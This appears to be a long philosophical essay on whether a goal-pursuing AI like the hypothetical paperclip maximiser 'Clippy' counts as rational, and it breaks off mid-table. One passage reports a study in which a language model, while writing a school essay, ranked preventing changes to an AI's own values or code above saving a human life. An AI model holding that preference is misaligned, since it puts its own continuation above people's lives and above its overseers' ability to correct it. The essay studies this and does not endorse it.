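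This is a practical problem for people who want AI systems to learn what humans value. In a 2020 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Shah agreed with the host's summary that to find out what people are trying to do, we have to work out how they are trying to do it. If someone puts off saving for retirement, we can't tell from her choices alone whether she doesn't care much about being poor at 70 or does care and is making a mistake. An observer who assumes perfect rationality will conclude that she doesn't care much, while one who allows for hyperbolic discounting, a common bias towards the near future, may conclude that she does.

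*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, takes another approach, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their method represents a situation as a causal graph, with extra variables for the mechanisms that determine how each thing depends on its causes. An experimenter changes one of these mechanisms and checks whether the system's way of choosing changes in response.

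Suppose we swap the wires so that the button for machine A starts machine B, and then give Clippy a chance to find out. Clippy will start pressing the other button. If we repaint the machines, it will carry on as before. This is evidence that it cares about paperclips and not about buttons or colours. The rock will lie still however we change the consequences of lying still. Judging by its program, the blue robot would keep shooting even if its laser turned things bluer.

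The test handles the rock well, but it can't distinguish every pair in the table. A compulsive loser also changes buttons when we swap the wires, because it always looks for the machine that will make *fewer* paperclips. If it behaves like this in everything it does, it is hard to see why we should say it wants paperclips. But suppose it also buys good wire, maintains its machines and looks for a cure for its habit of choosing the wrong one. Wanting paperclips explains nearly all of this, so it makes sense to count the choice of machine as an error. We can recognise an agent's failures only when much of its other behaviour serves its goal.

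### Whether language models have utility functions

Researchers have recently tried to measure the goals of real AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 large language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

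Their method allows for error. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which represents how much that utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability by means of the normal distribution. If *x* is ahead by 1 on average and each variance is 0.5, the model will choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The remaining 16 per cent of its choices go against its average preferences.

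Unlike the rock's utility function, this one can turn out to be wrong. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they hadn't used for fitting. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

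*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models answered similar questions about 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean an identical order. But on average 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it didn't do so for any region when it had no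 context.

These results are evidence against the models having a single, precise utility function, but they don't show that the models' values change with the task. A speechwriter who works for two politicians will defend different priorities on different days without changing her own. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a shift in a model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a related failure when models judge on behalf of a person who has described her preferences. If the answers came from one utility function, an offer's value should equal the item's value minus its price, but the models' answers about items and offers didn't fit this equation.

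*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such preferences work as goals. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman first fitted for seven models predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from a terminal illness. Some prompts offered an outcome the model had ranked highly, and others one it had ranked low.

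A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work done with a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against work from the same prompt without it. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund, because their work got worse when the outcome was harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no outcome attached.

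Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, and a preference that has no effect on an essay might still affect what a model does as an agent with real resources. But their result raises the problem of error in practice. We can say that the man on the windowsill irrationally failed to pursue his goal because a lifetime of other behaviour shows that he wanted to live. The main evidence that these models wanted anything is their answers to the multiple-choice questions, so it is more plausible that their rankings weren't goals than that they irrationally failed to work harder for the outcomes they wanted.

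## Whether having a goal gives a reason to pursue it

Suppose Clippy clearly has the goal of making paperclips, and enough of its behaviour serves that goal for us to tell its successes from its mistakes. Then "Clippy optimises for paperclips" describes Clippy, just as "beavers build dams" describes beavers. But people who call an agent rational often mean that it is doing what it *ought* to do. "Clippy ought to make paperclips" seems to go beyond the description, since someone could know everything about how Clippy behaves and still deny that it ought to behave that way.

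This suggests an objection to the identity claim. Norms of rationality may include evaluative commitments about what is good, worth wanting or worth counting that don't follow from the agent's own goal. If a rational Clippy does what it ought to do, and wanting paperclips isn't enough to make it true that it ought to make them, then being rational involves more than optimising.

### Coherence and reasons

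The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He intends to start one and knows that pressing a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for doing so. If he also intends to press the button, his attitudes are fully coherent. That doesn't settle whether he has any *reason* to press it, in the sense of a consideration that counts in favour of doing so.

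On a desire-based theory, an agent's reasons depend on what the agent wants for its own sake, so the madman ought to press the button. Both theories about the woman who poured petrol into her glass are desire-based, since they start from her desire for a gin and tonic. On a value-based theory, an agent's reasons depend on what is worth pursuing, whether or not the agent wants it, so the madman presumably has no reason to press the button.

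Desire-based and value-based theorists can agree that Clippy is coherent. The desire-based theorist will add that Clippy ought to make as many paperclips as it can. A value-based theorist might say that Clippy has reason to make some paperclips, because people need them to hold papers together, but no reason to make the trillionth.

In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons. We can often judge whether an agent is structurally rational while knowing very little about it. To decide whether a student's plan to go to medical school is substantively rational, we need to know what she has learned about her chances, the costs and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam, and doesn't intend to take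 it, we can tell that something is wrong without knowing any of this. Similarly, people who disagree about whether paperclips are worth making can agree that Clippy is incoherent if it doesn't intend to buy the wire that it thinks its warehouse requires.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind. On this usage, a coherent Clippy would not be irrational, however worthless its goal. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that this may be partly a dispute about words, since these philosophers don't deny that reasons exist or matter.

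### Bootstrapping

One argument tries to get from coherence to reasons. Stephen Darwall criticised it in 1983, and Kiesewetter and Worsnip reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. It is irrational not to intend the means that you believe your end requires.
2. So if you don't intend the means, you are failing to respond to your reasons.
3. So your reasons depend heavily on your ends.

In an example adapted from Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires a cleaver. If the argument works, Jo has created a strong reason to use a cleaver just by adopting a horrible end. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Darwall rejected the move from the first step to the second. Jo would be incoherent not to intend to use the cleaver, but wouldn't necessarily be ignoring a reason to use it.

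Clippy could bootstrap on a much larger scale. Suppose it intends to turn the Earth's crust into paperclips and believes that to do so it must intend to clear away the cities. Clippy would then be incoherent if it didn't intend to clear them. Whether it therefore *ought* to intend this depends on how we formulate the requirement to take the means to one's ends.

Let E stand for "Clippy intends the end", B for "Clippy believes that it will achieve the end only if it intends the means", M for "Clippy intends the means", and O for "it ought to be the case that". The requirement then has two possible forms:

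- Narrow scope: if E and B, then O(M)
- Wide scope: O(if E and B, then M)

Given the narrow-scope form and the facts that E and B are true, we can conclude O(M), so Clippy ought to intend to clear the cities. We can't draw this conclusion from the wide-scope form, because the "ought" there governs the whole conditional. The wide-scope requirement rules out a combination of attitudes, and Clippy can avoid the combination in more than one way. In the case of the warehouse, the two forms treat its options like this:

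| What the incoherent Clippy does | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the intention to buy wire | Complies | Complies |
| Gives up filling the warehouse | Requirement no longer applies | Complies |
| Stops believing that it needs wire | Requirement no longer applies | Complies |

On the wide-scope form, Clippy complies equally well by giving up the warehouse or by giving up paperclips altogether. This is awkward for anyone who accepts the identity claim and treats instrumental rationality as coherence. A Clippy that dropped its end whenever the means were troublesome would always satisfy the wide-scope requirement without making any paperclips, so it would hardly be optimising for them. Some philosophers think that rationality also forbids us to abandon our intentions arbitrarily, which would rule out the most erratic behaviour of this kind, but that requirement is separate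 from the rule about means and ends.

Someone who prefers the narrow-scope form can avoid bootstrapping by denying that we always ought to do what rationality requires. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's example concerns a related requirement, to intend what you believe you ought to do. Ava, an environmentalist, believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow-scope form, rationality requires her to intend to do so. That sounds monstrous if it means that she has a reason to do it, but much less so if it means only that nothing else would fit her belief. Mark Schroeder instead defends a narrow-scope principle about means and ends by restricting it to a *subjective* sense of "ought". In this sense, if you reasonably mistake petrol for gin, you ought to take a sip.

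### Problems with the wide-scope form

The wide-scope form also seems too permissive. If Clippy stops believing that it needs wire just because it doesn't intend to buy any, that is wishful thinking, yet Clippy complies with the rule as fully as if it had bought the wire. Defenders reply that the rule about means and ends forbids an incoherent combination of attitudes, while separate rules about which attitudes we may base on which others forbid giving up a well-supported belief for a bad reason.

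The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises a more serious problem. Suppose Clippy's designers have made it unable to give up its plan for the Earth's crust, and it can't give up its belief about the cities either. Then it can avoid incoherence only by intending to clear the cities. If we ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what we ought to do, then Clippy ought to intend this. So the wide-scope form may lead to bootstrapping after all, and in just the sort of agent the thought experiment was meant to describe.

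One reply is that we don't always have to do what is necessary for doing what we ought to do. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which requires first accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. So it seems he shouldn't accept, even though accepting is necessary.

Michael Bratman instead thinks we have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern our own lives, and incoherence is a failure to do so. An agent that can't revise an end doesn't govern itself in that part of its life, so it lacks this reason there. Bratman admits that the agent would still be *irrational* if it were incoherent, even though it would lack this reason to be coherent. Brunero objects that an agent might not know that its end is fixed. It might think the matter over carefully and decide to take the means, which looks like self-government. Clippy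 could easily be in that position.

Bratman's proposal also shows how hard it is to explain why anyone should be coherent for its own sake. Clippy has no interest in self-government unless it leads to more paperclips. Jonathan Way has suggested that an agent wastes mental effort if it intends an end but not the means, because it keeps monitoring its progress towards something it won't achieve. Clippy would care about the wasted effort, since it could use that effort to make paperclips, but then it has a reason to be coherent only because it wants paperclips.

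Niko Kolodny thinks the authority of coherence is an illusion. When we tell someone that rationality requires her to do something, he argues, we are pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do. If so, telling Clippy "rationally, you ought to buy wire" only points out that Clippy already believes it has reason to buy wire, assuming it has beliefs about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A woman knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, but instead she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes the plan requires. She has gone against her own belief about her reasons, yet she does seem to have corrected one fault, because she now intends the means she believes her plan requires.

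### Whether an agent must see its end as good

Christine Korsgaard gives a more direct argument that rationality needs evaluative content. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, she argues that the requirement to take the means to our ends can't stand alone. Her reasoning is roughly this:

1. If there is an instrumental requirement, an agent with an end *ought* to take the means to it.
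2. The bare fact that an agent is going to pursue something doesn't make it the case that it ought to do anything.
3. So the agent must regard its end as good in some sense, and think there is a reason to pursue it.
4. To regard its end in this way, the agent needs some principle about which ends to adopt.
5. So the instrumental requirement can't be the only requirement of practical reason.

If Korsgaard is right, the instrumental requirement applies to Clippy only if it regards paperclips as good, which is an evaluative judgement that goes beyond wanting them. If Clippy simply pursues paperclips, it would be very effective, but neither rational nor irrational.

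The third step is open to doubt, because people pursue *akratic* ends, which they adopt against their better judgement. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, notes that many of us are extraordinarily good at procrastinating. A lecturer may skip his class for a day at the beach without believing that the pleasure gives him any reason to do so. An embittered man may even choose to do something *because* it is bad. Wallace calls skill in pursuing such ends "cleverness" and regards it as a form of instrumental rationality. A procrastinator who forgets to invent an excuse has made a mistake by the standard of his own plan, even though he thinks the plan is bad.

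Korsgaard argued that a choice must involve accepting a general principle about reasons, since otherwise nothing would count as failing to carry out the choice. Wallace agrees that such failure must be possible, but he thinks having a plan is enough to make it possible. If Clippy plans to buy wire in order to fill a warehouse, it fails if it doesn't buy the wire, whether or not it thinks paperclips are worth making.

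This still leaves the question of why such a failure is irrational. Wallace's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, is that the incoherent agent has inconsistent beliefs:

1. Clippy intends to fill the warehouse, so it believes that it is possible for it to do so.
2. It believes that this isn't possible unless it intends to buy wire.
3. It knows that it doesn't intend to buy wire.
4. If it draws the obvious conclusion, it believes that it *isn't* possible for it to fill the warehouse, which contradicts its first belief.

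If this works, the requirement to take the means comes from the requirement to have consistent beliefs, and the argument doesn't depend on whether paperclips are good. But it may not fully explain instrumental rationality. Clippy might not have noticed that it lacks the intention, and Wallace would have to explain why overlooking this is irrational. The argument also can't explain what is wrong with intending both to fill the warehouse and to leave it empty, since each may be possible on its own. Still, akratic ends are a good reason to doubt that an agent has to approve of its end before it can pursue it rationally or irrationally.

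### Where the "ought" gets its authority

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, such as "if you intend to go to law school, take the admissions test", from categorical ones, such as "help someone who is drowning nearby". The first stops applying if you change your plans, but the second applies regardless of what you want. Many philosophers have found categorical imperatives mysterious, because it is hard to see what in the natural world could have such authority over us. They have usually seen no such problem with hypothetical imperatives.

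Jean Hampton argued in *The Authority of Reason* (1998) that anyone who rejects categorical imperatives because they claim an authority that doesn't come from our desires should reject hypothetical imperatives too. The requirement to take the means to our ends doesn't itself depend on a desire. If a woman intends to go to law school and knows that she must take a test to get in, she ought to take it or give up her plan, even if she has no desire to be instrumentally rational.

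The woman's ends determine what she ought to do, but Hampton asks why she ought to act on them at all. Someone who accepts that Clippy really ought to make paperclips, but dismisses as superstition the claim that it ought to spare people, has to explain why the first "ought" is less mysterious than the second.

Hampton's argument gives the two kinds of imperative the same status, but it doesn't show that either has authority. Philippa Foot pointed out that a rule of etiquette or a club rule can apply to you whatever your ends are, even though you may have no reason to follow it. The rule that you should take the means to your ends could be like that. A Clippy that fails to buy wire would then fall short of a standard, as a guest does by using the wrong fork, but it might have no reason to buy the wire.

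Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) replies on behalf of desire-based theories. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so the fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Schroeder proposes that a reason is, roughly, a fact that helps explain why an act would promote something the agent desires. If so, the woman's desire to study law already gives her a reason to take the test. She doesn't also need a desire to be rational, and there is no extra authority to explain. Similarly, a sale of cheap wire gives Clippy a reason to visit the shop. On this analysis, "Clippy has a reason to buy wire" has no evaluative content of the kind that would threaten the identity claim.

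The obvious objection is that a theory like this one implies that the madman and Jo have reasons too. But Schroeder and Joseph Raz have both suggested that we sometimes deny a reason exists because it is too weak to be worth mentioning. In Broome's example, killing yourself would relieve your hunger. Calling this a reason to kill yourself sounds absurd, but perhaps only because other reasons outweigh it so heavily.

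This explanation works less well for Clippy than for people. If a man briefly wants to burn down a hospital, his other desires will normally give him much stronger reasons not to. Clippy has only one terminal goal. If the weight of a reason depends on the strength of the desire behind it, and a hospital contains useful steel, Clippy has no competing reason strong enough to stop it from pulling the hospital down. Schroeder can resist this conclusion because he denies that weight depends so simply on strength of desire. But he then needs another account of what makes a reason weighty, and that account can't be based only on what Clippy wants.

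### Reasons without goals

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees with those who deny that our ends give us reasons to take the means. A would-be murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. Raz thinks our reasons come from the value of things, and that if we have an undefeated reason to do something worthwhile, we also have a reason to do what would make it possible. He calls this the facilitative principle, and it applies whether or not the worthwhile thing is one of our ends.

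Raz gives the example of Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. She has a reason to feed the child, even though feeding him isn't one of her ends. It would be strange to accept this but deny that she has a reason to buy food. Clippy is like Annabel, except that it cares only about paperclips. If surgeons need Clippy's steel to repair a hospital, Clippy has a reason to hand it over, and wanting to make paperclips from the steel is not a reason to keep it.

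However, agents also seem irrational when they fail to take the means to ends they have no reason to pursue. Jonathan Way, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. He still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means. Way also considers someone choosing between the beach and the mountains, when both are worth visiting. It isn't true that she ought to go to the beach, but once she decides to go, she would be irrational not to take the means.

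Raz accepts that people with evil ends can be irrational in the same way as people with good ones, but he thinks this is because they are functioning badly as agents, not because they violate a special norm of instrumental reason. Good eyesight is valuable because it generally helps us, even though we might sometimes be better off not seeing clearly. The ability to take means to ends is valuable for the same sort of reason, which doesn't imply that there is something good about every use of it. A Clippy that keeps forgetting to order wire is malfunctioning, even if its neighbours are better off as a result.

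Critics reply that incoherence seems to *call for* a response. When we notice that we intend an end but not the means, we feel some pressure to change our minds, and a standard of good functioning alone doesn't explain why. This is a fair objection to Raz's account of human beings, but it applies less clearly to Clippy, which might correct an incoherent plan automatically without feeling the pressure.

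Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further than Raz and argues that much of what philosophers call means-end reasoning isn't instrumental. If I knock on your door because I respect your privacy, knocking is part of respecting it, not a means of increasing the amount of respect for privacy in the world. Sylvan thinks the important relation is between our acts and the values for whose sake we perform them. Whether or not this is right about people, Clippy fits the instrumental picture much better than most of us do, because it treats paperclips as something to promote and doesn't treat anything as a value to respect.

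### The man who turns on radios

An example from Warren Quinn makes it harder to believe that goals provide reasons by themselves. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off, even though he didn't want to hear anything. The state may explain why he turns on a particular radio, but Quinn thought it didn't "make the act sensible". He concluded that such a disposition gave him no reason to turn on radios.

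Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add details that make the man look more like Clippy. His behaviour isn't a reflex, since it depends on what he believes. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. They also defend Quinn's verdict with an argument:

1. You have a reason to do something only if, on reflection, it would be rational for you to believe that you have one. (They mean reasons that bear on what it is rational for you to do with the information you have.)
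2. If the man reflects, he will find that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios and that nobody benefits from it. It wouldn't be rational for him to believe that he has a reason to do it.
3. So he has no such reason.

Smithies and Weiss think Quinn's radio man has no reason to turn on radios because he has no feelings about doing so. On their view, a desire gives us a reason because it disposes us to feel attracted to its object. The radio man is only motivated to turn radios on, so they deny that he has a desire at all. Quinn himself thought the man lacks a reason because he sees nothing good in turning on radios.

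Clippy plans further ahead than the radio man and would probably be much harder to stop. But with better planning and more resources, the radio man would turn on more radios without having any more reason to. If Quinn is right, Clippy has a reason to make paperclips only if it sees something good in them. On Smithies and Weiss's view, it has a reason only if it is disposed to feel drawn to them. The usual description of Clippy doesn't include either of these conditions.

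The comparison is a little unfair to Clippy, however, because we naturally picture the radio man as a person with friends and a job who wonders why he is wasting his time. Clippy has no other interests for paperclips to distract it from. Some of our confidence that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios may come from imagining what else he could be doing. But taking away his other interests doesn't do much to give him a reason. A man with no feelings or opinions, who does nothing but turn on radios, seems more like a machine than like someone who has gained a reason to turn them on.

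A desire-based theorist can accept Quinn's verdict by agreeing with Smithies and Weiss that the radio man's state isn't a desire. She then has to say what a desire involves besides a disposition to bring something about, and Clippy might lack whatever she adds. If Clippy were one of the alien systems Bostrom allows for, with nothing that clearly corresponds to a desire, it could make paperclips without having any desire-based reason to do so.

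### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street defends a view on which Clippy could have reasons without paperclips being valuable in themselves. As a constructivist, she thinks facts about our reasons depend on our own judgements about reasons and on what those judgements commit us to. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, an article critical of Street, illustrates this with a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, but doesn't realise that she can do so only by plane. In Street's view, the woman already has a reason to take a plane, because judging that you have reason to do something includes judging that you have reason to take the necessary means, whatever they turn out to be.

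If Clippy judges that it has conclusive reason to maximise paperclips, it has a reason to take the necessary means, including any it hasn't discovered yet. If it claimed to judge this and also to judge that it had no reason to take means it knew were necessary, Street would say that it hadn't really made either judgement.

Critics, including Allan Gibbard, have raised the case of an ideally coherent Caligula, who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. If Street is right, it seems that he does, and she accepts this sort of result. In a 2009 paper she defended what she called ideally coherent eccentrics, people whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent, including Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports, Street pointed out that the case is more complicated if his preferences change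 at midnight. He would then spend Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he had scheduled, and this conflict between his earlier and later selves could explain why he strikes us as irrational. If he doesn't mind the pain even when Tuesday comes, the conflict disappears. He is still very odd, but it is harder to say what mistake he is making.

Clippy's values are eccentric but highly coherent. If Street is right that no values exist independently of every agent's point of view, Clippy isn't overlooking anything when it prefers paperclips to people. We can still have excellent reasons to stop it, because our reasons depend on our own judgements, not Clippy's.

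But on Street's view, Clippy has reasons only if it has an evaluative attitude, which means it must take some things to call for others. The attitude can be as eccentric as we like, but a system that produces paperclips without ever regarding anything as worth doing has no point of view in her sense, and so no reasons.

The article on normative indeterminacy raises a difficulty about agents who contradict themselves. Suppose Clippy judges that it ought to run machine A rather than B, and also that it ought to run B rather than A. Street would say that neither is a genuine judgement, so neither gives Clippy a reason. But Clippy surely has some reason to run each machine if both make paperclips. Street can't derive these reasons from Clippy's judgement that it ought to make paperclips, because her principle covers only *necessary* means, and running A isn't necessary when B would do. If she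 extended the principle to every sufficient means, anyone who ought to relieve their hunger would have a reason to kill themselves, even if they firmly judged that they had none.

### "Rational" as a description

A defender of Clippy can avoid most of these disputes by using "rational" only to describe how well an agent's means fit its ends, given its beliefs. Kant observed that a poisoner needs to know what will kill his victim just as a doctor needs to know what will cure his patient. We can call both skilful without approving of the poisoner's goal.

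Bostrom preferred the word "intelligence" and wanted to predict what different systems would do. He warned that a system might fail every test of prudence or morality and still be very powerful. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states explicitly that the thesis describes which agents are possible and isn't meant to say "anything favorable about paperclips".

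Even the word "ought" seems to have a purely descriptive use. According to Way, Finlay holds that in one sense of the word, "if you intend the end, you ought to take the means" means roughly that you won't achieve the end unless you take the means. In this sense, we might say that a burglar ought to wear gloves. "Clippy ought to buy wire" would then mean that Clippy won't fill its warehouse unless it buys some, and a person who detests paperclips could agree.

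Way points out that anyone who holds this view still has to explain why failing to take the means is a *rational* failing. Finlay's sense of "ought" can't explain this alone. If the only wire left in the world is in a shed that Clippy has never heard of, Clippy ought, in this sense, to go to the shed, but it isn't irrational if it stays away. A defender of the view therefore has to count only the means that Clippy ought to take given its beliefs. This is easy to do, and it adds no judgement about whether paperclips are good.

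On this descriptive reading, the objection about reasons doesn't refute the identity claim, because calling Clippy rational doesn't imply that it ought, in any authoritative sense, to make paperclips. But then the defender can't use Clippy's rationality to show that it has good reason to carry on making paperclips. Similarly, the forum's readers could fairly call Jane rational in their sense for ordering her hamburger, but Pearce could still ask whether the cow's suffering gave her a reason to order something else.

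## What expected utility theory adds to the goal itself

On the descriptive reading, calling Clippy rational doesn't praise its goal, because "rational" only describes how well Clippy's means fit its end. But Clippy is often unsure what its acts will lead to, so it isn't always obvious which means fits best. Expected utility theory gives an answer. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes decision theories as formal accounts of the consistency that rationality demands between an agent's ends and its means. If wanting paperclips is enough to impose those demands, the identity claim stands. If it isn't, an agent that follows the theory is doing something more than pursuing its goal, even if nobody thinks paperclips are good.

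### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. A certain outcome is a lottery that gives it a probability of 1. Textbooks usually list four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent between them.
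- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then for some probability *p* between 0 and 1 it is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
- Independence: the agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers "L with probability *p*, otherwise N" to "M with probability *p*, otherwise N", whatever N is and whatever *p* is, as long as *p* is above 0.

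The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if ranking lotteries by the expected value of some utility function *u* gives the agent's order of preference. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

To measure Clippy's utility for 400 clips, we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1. By continuity, there is some probability *p* at which Clippy is indifferent between 400 clips for certain and a gamble that yields 1,000 clips with probability *p* and otherwise none. That probability is u(400). If it is 0.4, Clippy's utility may be proportional to the number of clips. If it is about 0.63, its utility may grow with the square root of the number, since √400/√1,000 ≈ 0.63. We had to ask Clippy about gambles to find this probability, so its utilities already reflect which gambles it prefers.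 The theorem therefore doesn't determine which gambles an agent that wants paperclips should take.

Clippy's goal already satisfies part of expected utility theory. Counting clips puts all certain outcomes in order, and if 1,000 is more than 400 and 400 is more than 200, then 1,000 is more than 200. For Clippy, the dispute is about how to handle risk, how to describe outcomes and what to believe.

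### Four hundred clips or a coin toss

Suppose Clippy can have either 400 clips for certain or a fair coin toss that gives 1,000 clips on heads and none on tails. If its utility for n clips is u(n) = n, the toss has an expected utility of 500 and the certain option 400, so Clippy takes the toss. If u(n) = √n, each extra clip still adds utility, but less than the one before. The certain option then has a utility of 20 and the toss an expected utility of only about 15.8, so Clippy takes the 400 clips.

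Both of these Clippies satisfy the axioms. A third kind of agent doesn't, and Lara Buchak has argued that it can be just as rational. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains that her theory adds a third ingredient, the agent's attitude to risk, to the usual utilities and probabilities. We start with the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and add each possible improvement on it in turn. A risk function *r* determines how much weight an improvement gets, given the probability of obtaining it. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

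REU = u(x₁) + Σᵢ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. If r(p) = p, this equals ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because an improvement with a 50 per cent chance gets a weight of only 25 per cent.

In Buchak's example, a man can take a dull job worth 4 units of utility or join a start-up. The start-up will bring him at least 1 unit, with an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of another 2 beyond that, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. Its expected utility is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, slightly more than the dull job's. If he replaces each probability p with r(p) = p², the start-up's value drops to 3.10, and he should take the dull job.

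Suppose Clippy has this risk function and values every clip equally. The toss is worth 0.25 × 1,000 = 250, so Clippy takes the 400.

| Utility | Risk function | 400 clips for certain | Coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(n) = n | r(p) = p | 400 | 500 | Toss |
| u(n) = √n | r(p) = p | 20 | 15.8 | 400 clips |
| u(n) = n | r(p) = p² | 400 | 250 | 400 clips |

All three Clippies prefer more clips to fewer, so they would agree on any choice between guaranteed amounts. But the goal of making "as many as possible" doesn't determine what they should choose when one option might produce either more or fewer clips than the other.

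The second and third Clippies would both swap the toss for 250 clips, since √250 is also about 15.8, but for different reasons. Suppose we promise Clippy another 10,000 clips whatever happens. The second Clippy now prefers the toss, because √n is nearly straight between 10,000 and 11,000 and giving up the 400 hardly matters to it. The third still takes the 400, because 10,250 is less than 10,400. The second is cautious because extra clips matter less to it once it has plenty, while the third cares equally about every clip but gives more weight to the worse outcome.

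Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, makes the same point with the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes each one equally. Thoma thinks he could be instrumentally rational either to keep 40 cookies or to trade them for a fair coin toss that gives him 100 on heads and none on tails, because it isn't clear which option serves his desire for cookies better. She doubts that it would normally be rational for him to give up 99 cookies for the same toss. The goal also settles some choices outright. If a coin toss gave Clippy 1,000 clips on heads and 500 on tails, taking 400 clips instead would leave Clippy with fewer however the coin landed.

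A defender of the identity claim might say that "as many paperclips as possible" was short for "the highest expected number of paperclips". We can build an agent with that aim, but it is no longer just a goal about how many paperclips the world contains, because an expected number depends on the agent's own probabilities. We could instead stipulate that Clippy's utility function is u(n) = n and that it obeys the axioms. That yields the right choice, but only because we have stipulated an attitude to risk as well as a desire for paperclips. Buchak argues that an agent can't get from its values to a choice without settling on some attitude to risk, even if it settles on the orthodox one.

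### Money pumps

Defenders of expected utility theory have tried to show that agents who break its axioms do badly by their own standards. Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job applicant who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. For a small fee, a dean repeatedly offers to swap the contract she holds for one she prefers. She soon has her first contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean offers her contract C again. Gustafsson argues that similar examples can support every axiom of the theory.

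The dean couldn't exploit Clippy this way, because Clippy ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips and so can't prefer 1,000 clips to 400, 400 to 200, and 200 to 1,000. The axiom that is seriously disputed is independence. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people seem to break it. Offered $1 million for certain, or a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, they take the certain million. Offered an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, they choose the chance of $5 million. But we can turn the first pair of options into the second by replacing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both. By independence, making the same change to both options shouldn't affect which one is better.

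The third Clippy also breaks independence. Suppose we toss a coin. On heads, Clippy gets 1,000 clips. On tails, it can have either 400 clips for certain or a second toss for 1,000 or nothing. Before the first toss, it values its two plans like this:

| Plan if the first toss is tails | Possible results | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
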